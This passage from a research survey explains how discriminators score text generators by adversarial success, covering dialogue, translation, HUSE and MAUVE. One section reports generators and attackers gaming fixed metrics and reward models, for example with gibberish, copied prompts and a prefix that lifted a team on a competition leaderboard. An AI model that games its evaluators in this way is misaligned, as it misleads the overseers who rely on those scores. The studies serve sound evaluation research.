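The other discriminators were trained on generated text, but theirs used real human lines taken at random from elsewhere as its "fake" examples, so it learned to recognize whether a reply belongs to the conversation. The training data was about 3.3 million passages from telephone calls, film scripts and subtitles, nearly all of them from subtitles.

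The first test used 300 passages from each source, half with the real reply and half with a random line. Three people judged every passage. The second test used only 60 passages per source, 30 of them with a reply written by a neural generator trained on subtitles.

| Accuracy | Telephone calls | Film scripts | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or random: discriminator | 58.3% | 67.7% | 73.7% |
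| Real or random: people | 67.0% | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| Real or generated: discriminator | 56.7% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Real or generated: people | 51.7% | 46.7% | 51.1% |

People were right about two thirds of the time with random lines. They often disagreed with each other, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One or two lines of context are often too little to rule out a reply, and people tended to accept odd replies when unsure. They accepted between 36% and 40% of the random lines as real.

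People did no better than guessing on generated replies, accepting between 66% and 80% of them as real, depending on the source. These rates don't show that the generator wrote like a person, because Bruni and Fernández had left out repeated replies and replies containing a placeholder for unknown words to keep the task from being trivial. Repetition was a well-known fault of such generators, and people judging one reply at a time could not notice it.

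The discriminator got 34, 38 and 42 passages right in the three sets of 60. The result for telephone calls could easily be luck, but the total of 114 out of 180 is 3.6 standard deviations above chance. Its judgments agreed little with those of the human majority, so it was not just a more reliable version of a human judge. When Bruni and Fernández examined its internal vectors, they found that the replies it accepted were more similar to the preceding lines than the replies it rejected. They suggested that it had picked up patterns people can't see, and left open whether such patterns could help build a system that talks to people.

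These figures are also not adversarial success in the usual sense, because the discriminator was not trained on the generator's own output. If it had been, it could have learned the generator's patterns and would probably have identified more of the replies as machine-written.

### Why the accuracies can't be compared

The discriminators were right 82.9% of the time for translations in 2001, 88.9% for the recurrent model's sentence endings, and 62.5% for emails. The lower accuracy on emails does not show that the email generator was the most humanlike of the three.

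One reason is that the discriminators differ. In *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model*, García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez (2025) tested several on the same German-to-English translations from Google. A leading detector of text from large language models was 49.5% accurate, no better than chance. A multilingual network was 64.0% accurate when it read only the translation and 75.5% accurate when it could also read the German. The adversarial success of these translations is therefore 0.50, 0.36 or 0.24, depending on the discriminator.

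Accuracy also depends on the length of the text. In *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios*, Chichirau, van Noord and Toral (2023) used the same type of classifier and the same translation system to compare lengths, and got 65.6% accuracy on single sentences and 81.1% on whole documents. The document classifier was trained first on sentences and then on documents. When trained only on the few hundred available documents, it got 62.6%, so longer texts help only if there is enough training data.

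Bowman and colleagues decoded with beam search, while Kannan and Vinyals used sampling. In Li and colleagues' dialogue results, that choice alone changed adversarial success by more than the difference between the novel and email experiments.

A discriminator's accuracy also depends on the human texts it is tested on. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) trained a discriminator that was at least 95% accurate for every decoding setting they tried. When they replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source, its average accuracy fell to 72%.

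For the same reasons, comparing discriminators' accuracies across decades doesn't show how much machine translation has improved. García-Romero and colleagues' 2025 multilingual network was right between 55% and 68% of the time when given only the translation, well below the 82.9% accuracy of the 2001 decision tree. Machine translation has improved since 2001, but the languages, the type of text and the discriminator are also different. The tree was trained on 180,000 sentences from one narrow field. The network was pretrained on a great deal of other text, then trained on at most about 16,500 sentences for any one language pair and system.

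Kannan and Vinyals suggested that research groups could share their discriminators, so that everyone could test new systems against the same collection. That would remove one source of variation, but it would create a worse problem, because a shared discriminator can favor bad systems. Chichirau and colleagues trained a classifier on translations by DeepL, a commercial system, and applied it to other systems of varying quality. Its accuracy rose with the systems' BLEU scores, with a correlation of about 0.70, so better translations were easier to detect. On one of the lowest-ranked systems, which translated from Finnish, the classifier was right only 30.5% of the time, which would have given that system an adversarial success of almost 0.7. The classifier had probably learned patterns specific to good translation systems. Training a new classifier of the same type for each system, as Corston-Oliver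 and colleagues proposed, avoids this problem.

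## Adversarial success in dialogue, and tests of the discriminator

Training a new discriminator for every generator doesn't guarantee that the discriminator is any good. A generator can score well either because its text is close to human writing or because the discriminator is too weak to find the differences. Li and colleagues, who introduced the term adversarial success, proposed two ways to check for this problem.

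### Seven systems that answer film dialogue

Li and colleagues trained their generators on OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles with roughly 80 million pairs of a line and its context, according to Jiwei Li's doctoral dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020). The basic generator was a recurrent network that wrote the next line from the previous two. To avoid dull and repetitive output, they removed very short replies from the training data and penalized repeated words during decoding.

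The discriminator was hierarchical. One recurrent network turned each line into a vector, a second combined these vectors into one for the whole conversation, and a final layer gave the probability that a person wrote the reply.

Li and colleagues compared seven systems. Three were the basic generator with beam search, greedy search and sampling. Two more used *mutual information*, which favors replies specific to the message. One of these generated a long list of candidates and reranked them by how well each reply predicted the message before it. This lowers the ranking of "I don't know", which could follow almost any message. The other penalized replies during decoding if they were likely regardless of the message. The last two systems were generators trained to produce replies that a discriminator would classify as human.

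| System | Adversarial success | Machine-vs-random accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Greedy search | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Mutual information, reranking | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Mutual information, penalty on generic replies | 0.090 | 0.880 |
| Sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |
| Adversarial training, one reward per reply | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, a reward per word | 0.098 | 0.952 |

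Sampling has by far the highest adversarial success, and no other system reaches 0.1. But many of the sampled replies were bad. The sampled reply to a question about how long someone had had "this falling sickness" was "well everything you did was totally untrue." Another reply consisted mostly of the word "objects".

The discriminator can identify replies generated by greedy or beam search from their predictable wording. Sampled replies can't be identified this way, so it often has to detect that a reply doesn't fit the conversation, which is harder.

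The last column shows the first of the two checks, *machine-vs-random accuracy*, which measures how well a classifier can tell the generated replies from human replies picked at random from other conversations. These random replies are natural English but unrelated to the message. If the accuracy is low for a system, its high adversarial success may come from randomness. Sampling has the lowest accuracy, 0.679, while the other systems are all at 0.88 or above.

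However, high machine-vs-random accuracy doesn't indicate quality. A classifier could easily distinguish random human lines from gibberish or from a generator that always writes "I don't know", and beam search, which produces stock phrases, scores 0.942. The check can cast doubt on a high adversarial success score but can't confirm it. A useful comparison would be how well the same classifier separates real replies from random ones.

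The scores are plausible, except for sampling. Reranking beats greedy search, which beats beam search, and Li and colleagues note that people ranked these methods in the same order in an earlier study. But the differences are so small that an evaluator would need about 1,900 held-out texts per system to tell 0.098 from 0.080 at the 5% significance level, and about 10,000 to tell 0.098 from 0.090.

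### Training against a discriminator

In the two adversarially trained systems, the generator samples a reply, and its reward is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote that reply. Training makes the reply more likely if the reward is higher than expected for that conversation, and less likely if it is lower. Meanwhile, the discriminator keeps training on new replies. Li and colleagues used a separate discriminator, with no shared parameters, to compute adversarial success.

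The simpler version gives every word in a reply the same reward. If the message is "what's your name" and the reply is "I don't know", it penalizes "I" as much as the other words, although a good answer such as "I am John" also starts with "I". The other version estimates a separate reward for each word by completing the reply five times from that point and averaging the discriminator's scores.

When trained on rewards alone, the generator got much worse after a few hours, because the rewards indicated that its replies were bad without showing what a good one looks like. Li and colleagues solved this by alternating reward-based training with ordinary training on human replies.

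Three crowd workers then judged each of 200 items, comparing the adversarially trained system with a mutual information system. For single replies, they preferred the adversarially trained system 62% of the time and the mutual information system 18% of the time, with 20% ties. For three-turn conversations that each system held with itself, they preferred the adversarially trained system 72% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

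An earlier system from the same group used hand-written rewards for qualities such as being easy to answer. Against mutual information, it won by only 40% to 36% on single replies but by 72% to 12% on longer conversations. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the discriminator's reward improved individual replies in a way the hand-written ones had not.

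The human result is consistent with the adversarial success scores, but this is only one comparison, and it left out sampling, where the score and human readers are most likely to disagree. Li and colleagues also tried the same training on machine translation and saw no clear improvement. They suspect it helps most in tasks where many different outputs are acceptable.

### Four tests with known answers

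A discriminator that labels texts at random gives every generator an adversarial success of 0.5, and so does one that gives every text the same label. Developers can't identify such a bad classifier in the usual way, by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, because accuracy would also be low if the generator were good.

Li and colleagues therefore built four situations in which they knew the score a perfect discriminator should get. The last column of the table adds the score a coin flip would get.

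| Texts labeled human | Texts labeled machine | Right score | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generated dialogues | Generated dialogues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | Dialogues made of random lines | 0 | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | The same, with the line after the reply in place of the reply | 0 | 0.5 |

The *evaluator reliability error* (ERE) is the average distance from the right score. With $a_i$ for the discriminator's adversarial success in test $i$ and $g_i$ for the right score,

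$$\text{ERE} = \frac14 \sum_{i=1}^{4} |a_i - g_i|.$$

Li and colleagues tested four discriminators. Two were neural networks, the hierarchical network and one that joined the vectors of the lines. The other two were support vector machines. One used only single words, and the other combined words, the hierarchical network's vectors, and the probabilities of the reply given the message and of the message given the reply. Errors across all four ranged from 0.152 to 0.232.

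These errors are only slightly lower than a coin flip's. A coin flip gets the first two tests exactly right and misses each of the other two by 0.5, so its ERE is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25.

No discriminator can do badly on the first two tests except by chance. Both labels apply to the same kind of text, so there is nothing to learn, and any discriminator's expected accuracy on held-out text is 50%. Nearly all of the error must therefore come from the last two tests. If the first two have no error, the last two have an average adversarial success of twice the ERE and an average accuracy of $1 - 2 \times \text{ERE}$.

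| Discriminator | ERE | Implied average accuracy on the last two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.25 | 50% |
| Support vector machine, single words | 0.232 | 54% |
| Neural network, joined vectors | 0.209 | 58% |
| Hierarchical neural network | 0.193 | 61% |
| Support vector machine, combined features | 0.152 | 70% |

(Chance deviations in the first two tests would make the true accuracies slightly higher.)

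Li and colleagues chose the hierarchical network for their main results, although it was not the most reliable, because it learns directly from the text without hand-picked features. On the last two tests, it gave misplaced human lines an average adversarial success of about 0.39, higher than any generator in their study. Yet the same type of discriminator was over 95% accurate on text from greedy and beam search. It recognized predictable wording well but often missed lines that don't belong, which helps explain why sampling scored so well.

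Treating 0 as the right score in the last two tests is probably too strict, though. Some lines, such as "Yes", fit almost anywhere, and a line that comes one turn too early is usually still on topic. When Bruni and Fernández asked people to tell real replies from random ones, they were correct about two thirds of the time. People who did equally well on both of these tests would have an ERE of about 0.17, slightly worse than that of Li and colleagues' best discriminator. The data and tasks differed, but a discriminator can clearly have an ERE well above 0 without being worse than a person.

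None of the four tests compares human text with generated text, so even an ERE of zero would not show that the discriminator can recognize a particular generator's faults.

### Searching for bad replies that score well

Another way to test a discriminator is to look for bad text that it accepts. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) calls the robustness of automatic metrics under-researched. It says researchers had found that removing punctuation or certain words from a reply didn't lower the scores of some trained metrics.

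In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to make a discriminator more robust by attacking it repeatedly. They started with one trained to pick the human reply to a Reddit message over a reply from DialoGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-2. In each round, they trained a generator to write replies that the discriminator would accept as human, then trained the discriminator on those replies until it recognized them as machine-written.

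The generator restarted from its original state in every round, because once it had learned to write gibberish, it was hard to train back toward normal English. The classifier trained on attacks from the latest and all earlier rounds, so that it could still detect the older ones. To keep the attacks varied, the generator wrote at several different temperatures. It was trained to raise the score $\sqrt{s_M s_R}$, where $s_M$ is the probability that a person wrote the reply and $s_R$ is the probability that the reply belonged to the conversation. The score is low if either probability is low.

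After about 30 rounds, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 75% on all the attacks so far. The table compares it with the original classifier. "Parrot" is a program that copies a line from the conversation.

| Accuracy on replies from | Original classifier | After the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| DialoGPT, greedy | 0.807 | 0.877 |
| DialoGPT, sampling | 0.458 | 0.695 |
| Trained attackers, worst case | 0.518 | 0.853 |
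| GPT-3, greedy | 0.699 | 0.857 |
| GPT-3, sampling | 0.460 | 0.626 |

The training helped even with GPT-3, which it had not used. Sampling was again the hardest case. The original classifier scored below 50% on sampled replies from both models, even though one of them had generated its training data.

When Gao and colleagues left out the restarts and the earlier attacks, the worst case fell to 0.410. Without the measures that kept the attacks varied, it fell to 0.350, because the generator tended to find one kind of reply that worked for nearly every message.

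Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, then attacked this classifier and five other trained metrics. They kept each metric fixed and trained another chatbot, Blenderbot, to score as high as it could on three sets of everyday conversations. The chatbot usually ended up copying the conversation, giving the same answer to everything, or filling in a fixed template.

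The strategy that scored highest on Gao and colleagues' classifier was giving the same reply to every message. On one dataset, that reply was a string of exclamation marks, numbers and swear words, which scored 0.813 on average, while human replies scored 0.0024. The classifier was trained on Reddit, and human replies also scored below 0.001 on a second dataset and 0.12 on the third. Its correlations with crowd workers' ratings were 0.154, 0.385 and −0.099.

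It was the only one of the six metrics that gave low scores to copied text. But on two of the datasets it also gave human replies scores close to zero, so its low scores for copying there are little evidence that the training worked.

Simple changes can also fool a trained metric. Vasselli and Watanabe (2024), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, tested DialogRPT, a set of Reddit-trained models that includes the human-or-machine classifier Gao and colleagues had started from. DialogRPT's combined score stayed the same or rose in 99% of cases when they put "teacher:" in front of a human reply, and in 80% of cases when they shuffled the reply's words. Adding "teacher:" had already moved one team up five places on the leaderboard of a 2023 competition for chatbots that act as teachers.

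DialogRPT's combined score had almost no correlation with overall human ratings, but a high correlation didn't guarantee robustness. GPT-4, used as a judge, had the highest correlation, at 0.70. It rarely rated a copy of the previous line as highly as the real reply, but when "user:" was added to the front of a reply, it scored the reply at least as high as the original 67% of the time, though many of these cases were probably ties. UniEval, a trained metric with a correlation of 0.29 in its original form, scored the altered reply at least as high only 7% of the time.

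### Attacks written by a language model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, introduced AdvEval, which uses a large language model to search for bad replies that a metric overrates and good replies that it underrates. For dialogue, Google's PaLM 2 wrote candidate replies and graded them from 0 to 100 as a stand-in for human judges. AdvEval then added the ten candidates with the largest gap between this grade and the metric's score to the next prompt as examples to improve on.

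In one conversation, a diner asks whether a dish is good. The metric scored the good answer "You'll never eat better" too low and the bad answer "I have never had it" too high.

Chen and colleagues attacked 12 metrics on 11 datasets of dialogue, summaries and questions. For dialogue, about 85% of attempts to make a metric underrate a good reply succeeded, as did 92.5% of attempts to make one overrate a bad reply. BLEU underrated the good reply every time. But human annotators agreed with PaLM 2's assessment of only 75% of the dialogue replies they checked, so the true success rates may be considerably lower.

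Chen and colleagues also tried to fix one of the metrics by training it on 3,649 AdvEval examples, but this barely helped. AdvEval's success rate on good replies fell from 95% to 93% on one dataset and did not change on the other two. The same kind of training worked well against TextFooler, an older method that replaces single words. TextFooler's success rate on good replies fell from between 39% and 52% to under 10%. Repetitive attacks are easy to learn from, but AdvEval's replies probably had too little in common for the training to help much.

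The same problem affects *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers and then guide its training. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model rated highly and another rated poorly. In tests on three leading reward models, human judges confirmed that the targeted model had overrated between 79% and 100% of these answers. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and another to answers without punctuation.

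The attack stopped working on a reward model after two rounds of adding such answers to its training data. But the method finds only answers that two reward models disagree on, so it misses any that both overrate. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a top-ranked reward model could still score gibberish above answers from GPT-5.

Most of the metrics in these studies rate quality or relevance and are not discriminators. All the attacks also depend on the metric staying fixed while the attacker adapts to it. Adversarial success is less vulnerable if the evaluator trains a new discriminator on the generator's output, because the discriminator would soon learn to recognize a reply that never changes. The metric is vulnerable again when groups share a fixed discriminator, or when a developer tries hundreds of versions of a generator and keeps the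 one that scores best against the same discriminator.

### A recent case that resembles sampling

In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play the customer in technical support chats, so that developers could test support systems with them. They trained three discriminators for each model. The first was a pretrained network that saw the conversation so far. The second used only counts of words and short phrases in the customer's message. The third used the same kind of counts after GPT-4.1 mini had translated everything into polite English, which removes many superficial clues.

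The table shows the adversarial success of single messages. The last column gives Elo ratings based on 333 votes by volunteers, who compared whole conversations and chose the more realistic one. A higher rating means more wins against stronger opponents. Real conversations were rated 1111.

| Generator | Network | Word counts | Word counts, polite English | Human rating for realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
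| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 947 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5 billion | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1103 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 992 |
| GPT-4o mini, not fine-tuned | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 845 |

All three discriminators ranked Gemma first by a wide margin, but people found its conversations less realistic than Qwen's or Llama's and rated the customers it simulated the least coherent of all. Its messages were also the most varied, slightly more varied than real customers' messages, and the least similar to what the real customer had written. This looks like a milder version of the sampling problem, and a machine-vs-random test could help confirm it.

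Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between single messages and whole conversations. When the network judged whole conversations, it ranked Qwen best and GPT-4o mini worst, as people did, but it still put Gemma ahead of Llama.

### What a sound report should include

A reader can judge an adversarial success score properly only if the report includes the following.

- *How the evaluator trained the discriminator.* Each generator needs its own, trained on the same amount of data. In *DIAL* (2025), a study of simulated chat users, each discriminator learned from 1,600 sessions and was tested on 400 others. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) applies one fixed classifier to several simulators, and acknowledges that the result doesn't measure whether they are statistically indistinguishable from people.
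- *The margin of error.* With 400 held-out texts, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. The split into training and test data matters too, so *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports averages over five random splits.
- *The result of each constructed test.* The average hides the two tests that matter. Results from people on the same tests would show how much to expect of a discriminator.
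- *Machine-vs-random accuracy*, next to the same classifier's accuracy on real against random human replies.
- *What the discriminator relies on.* A second classifier that receives only the length of each reply would show how much of the accuracy length can explain. This was a real problem for Kannan and Vinyals, whose discriminator favored long replies even when they made no sense. Repeating the test on normalized text, as Veyret and colleagues did, does the same for spelling and tone.
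- *The decoding settings of every generator*, including the temperature.
- *Scores for deliberately altered text.* *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) tests whether a metric's score falls when someone damages a text, and whether it rises when someone pads the text without adding information. A metric passes the padding test if its score doesn't rise significantly, so the number of texts matters here as well, because a small sample can miss a real increase.
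- *A human comparison that includes the top-scoring generator*, with a measure of how far the raters agree. In *DIAL*, raters looked at 100 pairs of real and simulated sessions for each simulator and tried to pick the real one. Their agreement on how to rank the four simulators was only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they all had experience with the simulators.

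## Whether text that passes as human is good text

Even a reliable discriminator measures only how closely a generator's text resembles human writing, while developers usually want to know whether the text is good. Several groups have compared discriminators with human judges to find out how far resemblance can serve as a measure of quality, first for machine translation and later for stories, chat and live conversation.

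### A classifier's confidence as a grade

Kulesza and Shieber (2004), in *A Learning Approach to Improving Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, wanted to grade single translated sentences, which BLEU does badly. They used 633 English translations of Chinese sentences that people had rated from 1 to 5. BLEU correlated with these ratings at 0.25. The best standard metric, which counts the word edits needed to turn the output into a reference, reached 0.29. The human judges' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.46.

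Kulesza and Shieber objected to training a program to predict human ratings because it takes a great many ratings, and these go out of date as translation systems change. A classifier that separates human from machine translations needs no ratings, so a developer can retrain it for every new system.

Kulesza and Shieber trained a support vector machine on 14,120 translations, half of them human. Its features came from existing metrics, such as n-gram precision and length relative to the references, so unlike most discriminators for dialogue, it depended on reference texts. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes, and they graded each translation by its position relative to that boundary, with higher grades for translations farther toward the human side.

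The classifier labeled only 64.4% of held-out translations correctly, but its grades correlated with human ratings at 0.38, halfway between the best standard metric and a human judge. Kulesza and Shieber also compared many versions of the classifier with different settings, and found a correlation of 0.855 between a version's accuracy and its agreement with human ratings. If that held generally, a developer could choose the most accurate classifier without collecting human ratings.

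Albrecht and Hwa (2007), in *A Re-examination of Machine Learning Approaches for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, found that more accurate classifiers don't always produce grades that agree better with human ratings. They pointed out that Kulesza and Shieber's search had concentrated on settings close to the best one, so the relation might hold only near those settings. Albrecht and Hwa spread their own settings evenly over a wide range and used 5,514 rated translations, 919 from each of six systems. Accuracy and agreement still tended to rise together, but loosely. Among classifiers that were about 80% accurate, the correlation between grades and ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.35.

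Adding features made the grades worse. With Kulesza and Shieber's nine features, the grades correlated with human ratings at 0.42. With 53 features, the correlation was only 0.36, although the classifier reached nearly 90% accuracy. The extra features may have helped it recognize traits common to all six systems' output instead of differences in quality, as probably happened with Gamon and colleagues' classifier. When Albrecht and Hwa chose the larger classifier's settings by agreement with ratings instead of by accuracy, the correlation rose to 0.42.

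### Are ratings worth paying for?

Albrecht and Hwa also trained a regression model to predict the human rating directly. They trained it and a classifier on the 2003 Chinese translations, then applied both to systems from other years or for another language. The table gives correlations with human ratings.

| Test set | Trained on ratings | Trained on human-or-machine labels | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
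| Chinese, 2002 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.269 |
| Arabic, 2003 | 0.466 | 0.384 | 0.423 |
| Chinese, 2004 | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.588 |

On all three sets, the regression model did best and the classifier did worse than BLEU, even though Albrecht and Hwa had used some ratings to tune the classifier.

Regression also needed fewer rated sentences than Kulesza and Shieber had feared. A model with nine features stopped improving after training on about 1,000, with another 919 used for tuning. The one with 53 features needed about 2,000 for training before it overtook METEOR, a metric that gives credit for matching word stems. The classifier's training data also requires some human work, because somebody has to write the human translations.

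The evidence on whether ratings go out of date is mixed. A gap of one year is short, and another of Albrecht and Hwa's results suggests that they may. When they left the best of the six systems out of the training data, the regression model's correlation on the 2004 set fell from 0.60 to 0.57. Leaving out the worst system raised it to 0.62. A model apparently learns little about strong systems from ratings of weak ones, so the model will probably get worse as systems improve. Albrecht and Hwa suggest occasionally having people rate a small sample from newer systems.

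### Text that fools people but not classifiers

More human-like translations also tended to be better translations, but in open-ended text, a change that makes a generator more convincing to people can make it easier for a classifier to detect. Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues showed this in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), using GPT-2 with three decoding methods. For each method, they trained a BERT classifier on about 250,000 generated passages and as many excerpts from web pages. They also had university students work through ten examples as a group, then judge whether a passage came from a person or a machine. The table shows accuracy on 192-token passages.

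| Decoding | Discriminator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 40 likeliest tokens | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Plain sampling | 79% | 71% |

Top-k output was the hardest for people and the easiest for the discriminator. The explanation takes several steps.

1. Plain sampling sometimes picks an unsuitable word, and the passage then contradicts itself, states something false or wanders off topic.
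2. Readers are good at noticing such mistakes, and one may be enough to give the passage away.
3. Top-k sampling rules out most unsuitable words, so these mistakes become rarer and the passage reads smoothly.
4. With the unlikely words gone, common words occur too often. For the first word that the model generated, 500 different tokens made up 80% of top-k's choices. Human text and the other two methods needed at least 1,100.
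5. A reader who sees one passage at a time can't notice that common words are slightly too common. A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of passages learns this easily.

The pattern is clear for top-k but not for the other two methods. In the table, people were better at detecting text from nucleus sampling than from plain sampling, even though plain sampling is more random. With only 50 generated passages per method, that difference could be chance, and Ippolito and colleagues treat the two as equally hard for people.

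Top-k passages were easy to detect partly because, without a prompt, they always start with one of the same 40 tokens. A discriminator given only two tokens was right about 90% of the time. When the passage started with one word of human text, its accuracy fell to about 65%.

Whether text passes as human also depends on who judges it. Crowd workers who did the same task without the training examples were right about half the time, while the best students reached 85% or more. Two students judging the same passage agreed only 59% of the time.

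A developer choosing among these three methods would pick plain sampling based on adversarial success, but top-k based on how well the text fooled readers. Neither criterion directly measures the quality of the text, because the students judged where a passage came from, not how well it was written.

### Adding human ratings to model probabilities

People overlook a lack of variety, and discriminators often fail to detect nonsense. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, combined human ratings with the generator's probabilities in a score called HUSE, which is meant to detect both faults.

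They started from the best possible discriminator, which labels each text by its more likely source. However long the text is, this discriminator needs only two numbers: the probability $H_q(x)$ that a person answers prompt $q$ with text $x$, and the probability $M_q(x)$ that the generator does. An ordinary discriminator doesn't have these probabilities, so it has to learn from thousands of examples how to tell which source is more likely.

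The generator supplies $M_q(x)$. Nobody knows $H_q(x)$, so Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how typical each sentence was, and averaged the answers. For sentences from Reddit, this average correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence actually occurred. With $\text{HJ}$ for the average rating, the two features are

$$\phi = \left[\frac{\log M_q(x)}{\text{length of } x},\ \text{HJ}\right].$$

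They computed these features for 100 human and 100 generated sentences. A simple classifier then labeled each sentence by a vote of its 16 nearest neighbors among the others. If $e(\cdot)$ is the share of sentences that the classifier gets wrong with the given features, then

$$\text{HUSE} = 2\,e(\phi), \qquad \text{HUSE-Q} = 2\,e(\text{HJ}), \qquad \text{HUSE-D} = 1 + \text{HUSE} - \text{HUSE-Q}.$$

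HUSE is twice this classifier's adversarial success, so it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the generated text is indistinguishable from human text. HUSE-Q uses only the human ratings and measures quality. HUSE-D measures diversity by how much the classifier improves when it also uses the generator's probabilities, since any improvement must come from a difference the raters couldn't see.

A greedy generator might answer "Are you coming tonight?" with "yes" every time. A rater who sees one reply has no reason to object. But some people answer "no" or "not sure", and the generator gives those replies a probability of zero, so a classifier that receives the generator's probabilities can recognize them as human.

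| Task | Temperature | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Reddit chat | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Reddit chat | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

Lowering the temperature made headlines and chat replies look almost human to the raters, with HUSE-Q rising to 0.92. But the overall score fell because the generator had stopped producing much of what people write. For example, at the lower temperature it was extremely unlikely to write the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office", since "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's president and general manager.

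With 200 sentences, the standard error of HUSE is about 0.06, so the fall from 0.56 to 0.49 for chat could be chance. The fall from 0.53 to 0.26 for headlines is too large to be chance.

HUSE is expensive because evaluating one setting of one generator takes 4,000 ratings. It also can't score every system, because it needs the generator's probabilities, which the developer may not disclose. Even with those probabilities, methods such as top-k and nucleus sampling are hard to score. They give many human sentences a probability of exactly zero, and HUSE uses the logarithm of the probability, which is undefined at zero. As with any imperfect discriminator, a high score can't prove that the generator's text is close to human writing.

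HUSE-Q also measures quality only narrowly. The workers rated how typical a sentence was, so an excellent but unusual headline could get a low rating.

### Comparing two distributions without raters

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, proposed a cheaper score for the same two faults. It needs no human ratings and no trained discriminator. Let $P$ be the distribution of human text and $Q$ the generator's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(Q|P)$ is large when the generator writes things people rarely write. $\text{KL}(P|Q)$ is large when people write things the generator rarely writes, and infinite if the generator never writes some of them, as with the one that always answers "yes". To avoid infinite values, Pillutla and colleagues compare each distribution with a mixture of the two,

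$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q.$$

As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points

$$\big(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}\big)$$

trace a curve. MAUVE is the area under it, and it equals 1 only if the distributions are identical. The constant $c$, normally 5, spreads the scores out without changing the order of the curves.

The program groups similar texts to make the calculation possible. A language model turns each human and generated text into a vector, a clustering method sorts the vectors into 500 groups, and the program counts the texts of each kind in each group. It uses these counts in place of $P$ and $Q$. Grouping can hide differences between the two kinds of text, so the score is more likely to be too high than too low, apart from sampling error.

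For the largest GPT-2 model writing web text, MAUVE was 0.02 with greedy search, 0.88 with plain sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. Readers also preferred nucleus to plain sampling. Pillutla and colleagues had crowd workers compare passages from four sizes of GPT-2, each with two decoding methods. MAUVE's ranking of these eight settings correlated with the workers' ranking at 0.95 for how human-like the text was, 0.86 for how sensible and 0.81 for how interesting. With eight settings, a correlation of 0.95 means that the two rankings differed only by swaps within two pairs of neighbors.

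MAUVE also ranked generators much as trained discriminators did, with correlations of 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories. This seems to conflict with Ippolito and colleagues' finding that people and discriminators disagree, but the two studies compared generators that differed in different ways. MAUVE's human comparison used four model sizes. A larger model makes fewer mistakes of every kind, so human ratings and statistical scores should both improve with size. The comparison didn't include top-k sampling, which removes the mistakes readers notice by distorting word frequencies in ways that discriminators detect. Human-likeness is therefore a better guide to quality when generators differ in competence than when they differ mainly in decoding.

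### When judges choose the machine

People in these studies read finished text, whereas judges in a Turing test can ask questions. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's experiment, released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen, then decided which one was human (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, *Inverse Turing Bench*, 2026). The successful version of GPT-4.5 had instructions to play an introverted, nerdy college student who was into internet culture.

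A generator that wrote exactly like people would be chosen as the human 50% of the time, so a rate of 73% doesn't mean "more than human". It shows that the two kinds of conversation differed, since a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of games. If the two conversations in a game are treated as independent, the total variation distance between the two kinds must be at least about 0.27. A discriminator trained on labeled transcripts would learn to reverse those verdicts, but the judges had no labels, so they could repeatedly be wrong in the same direction.

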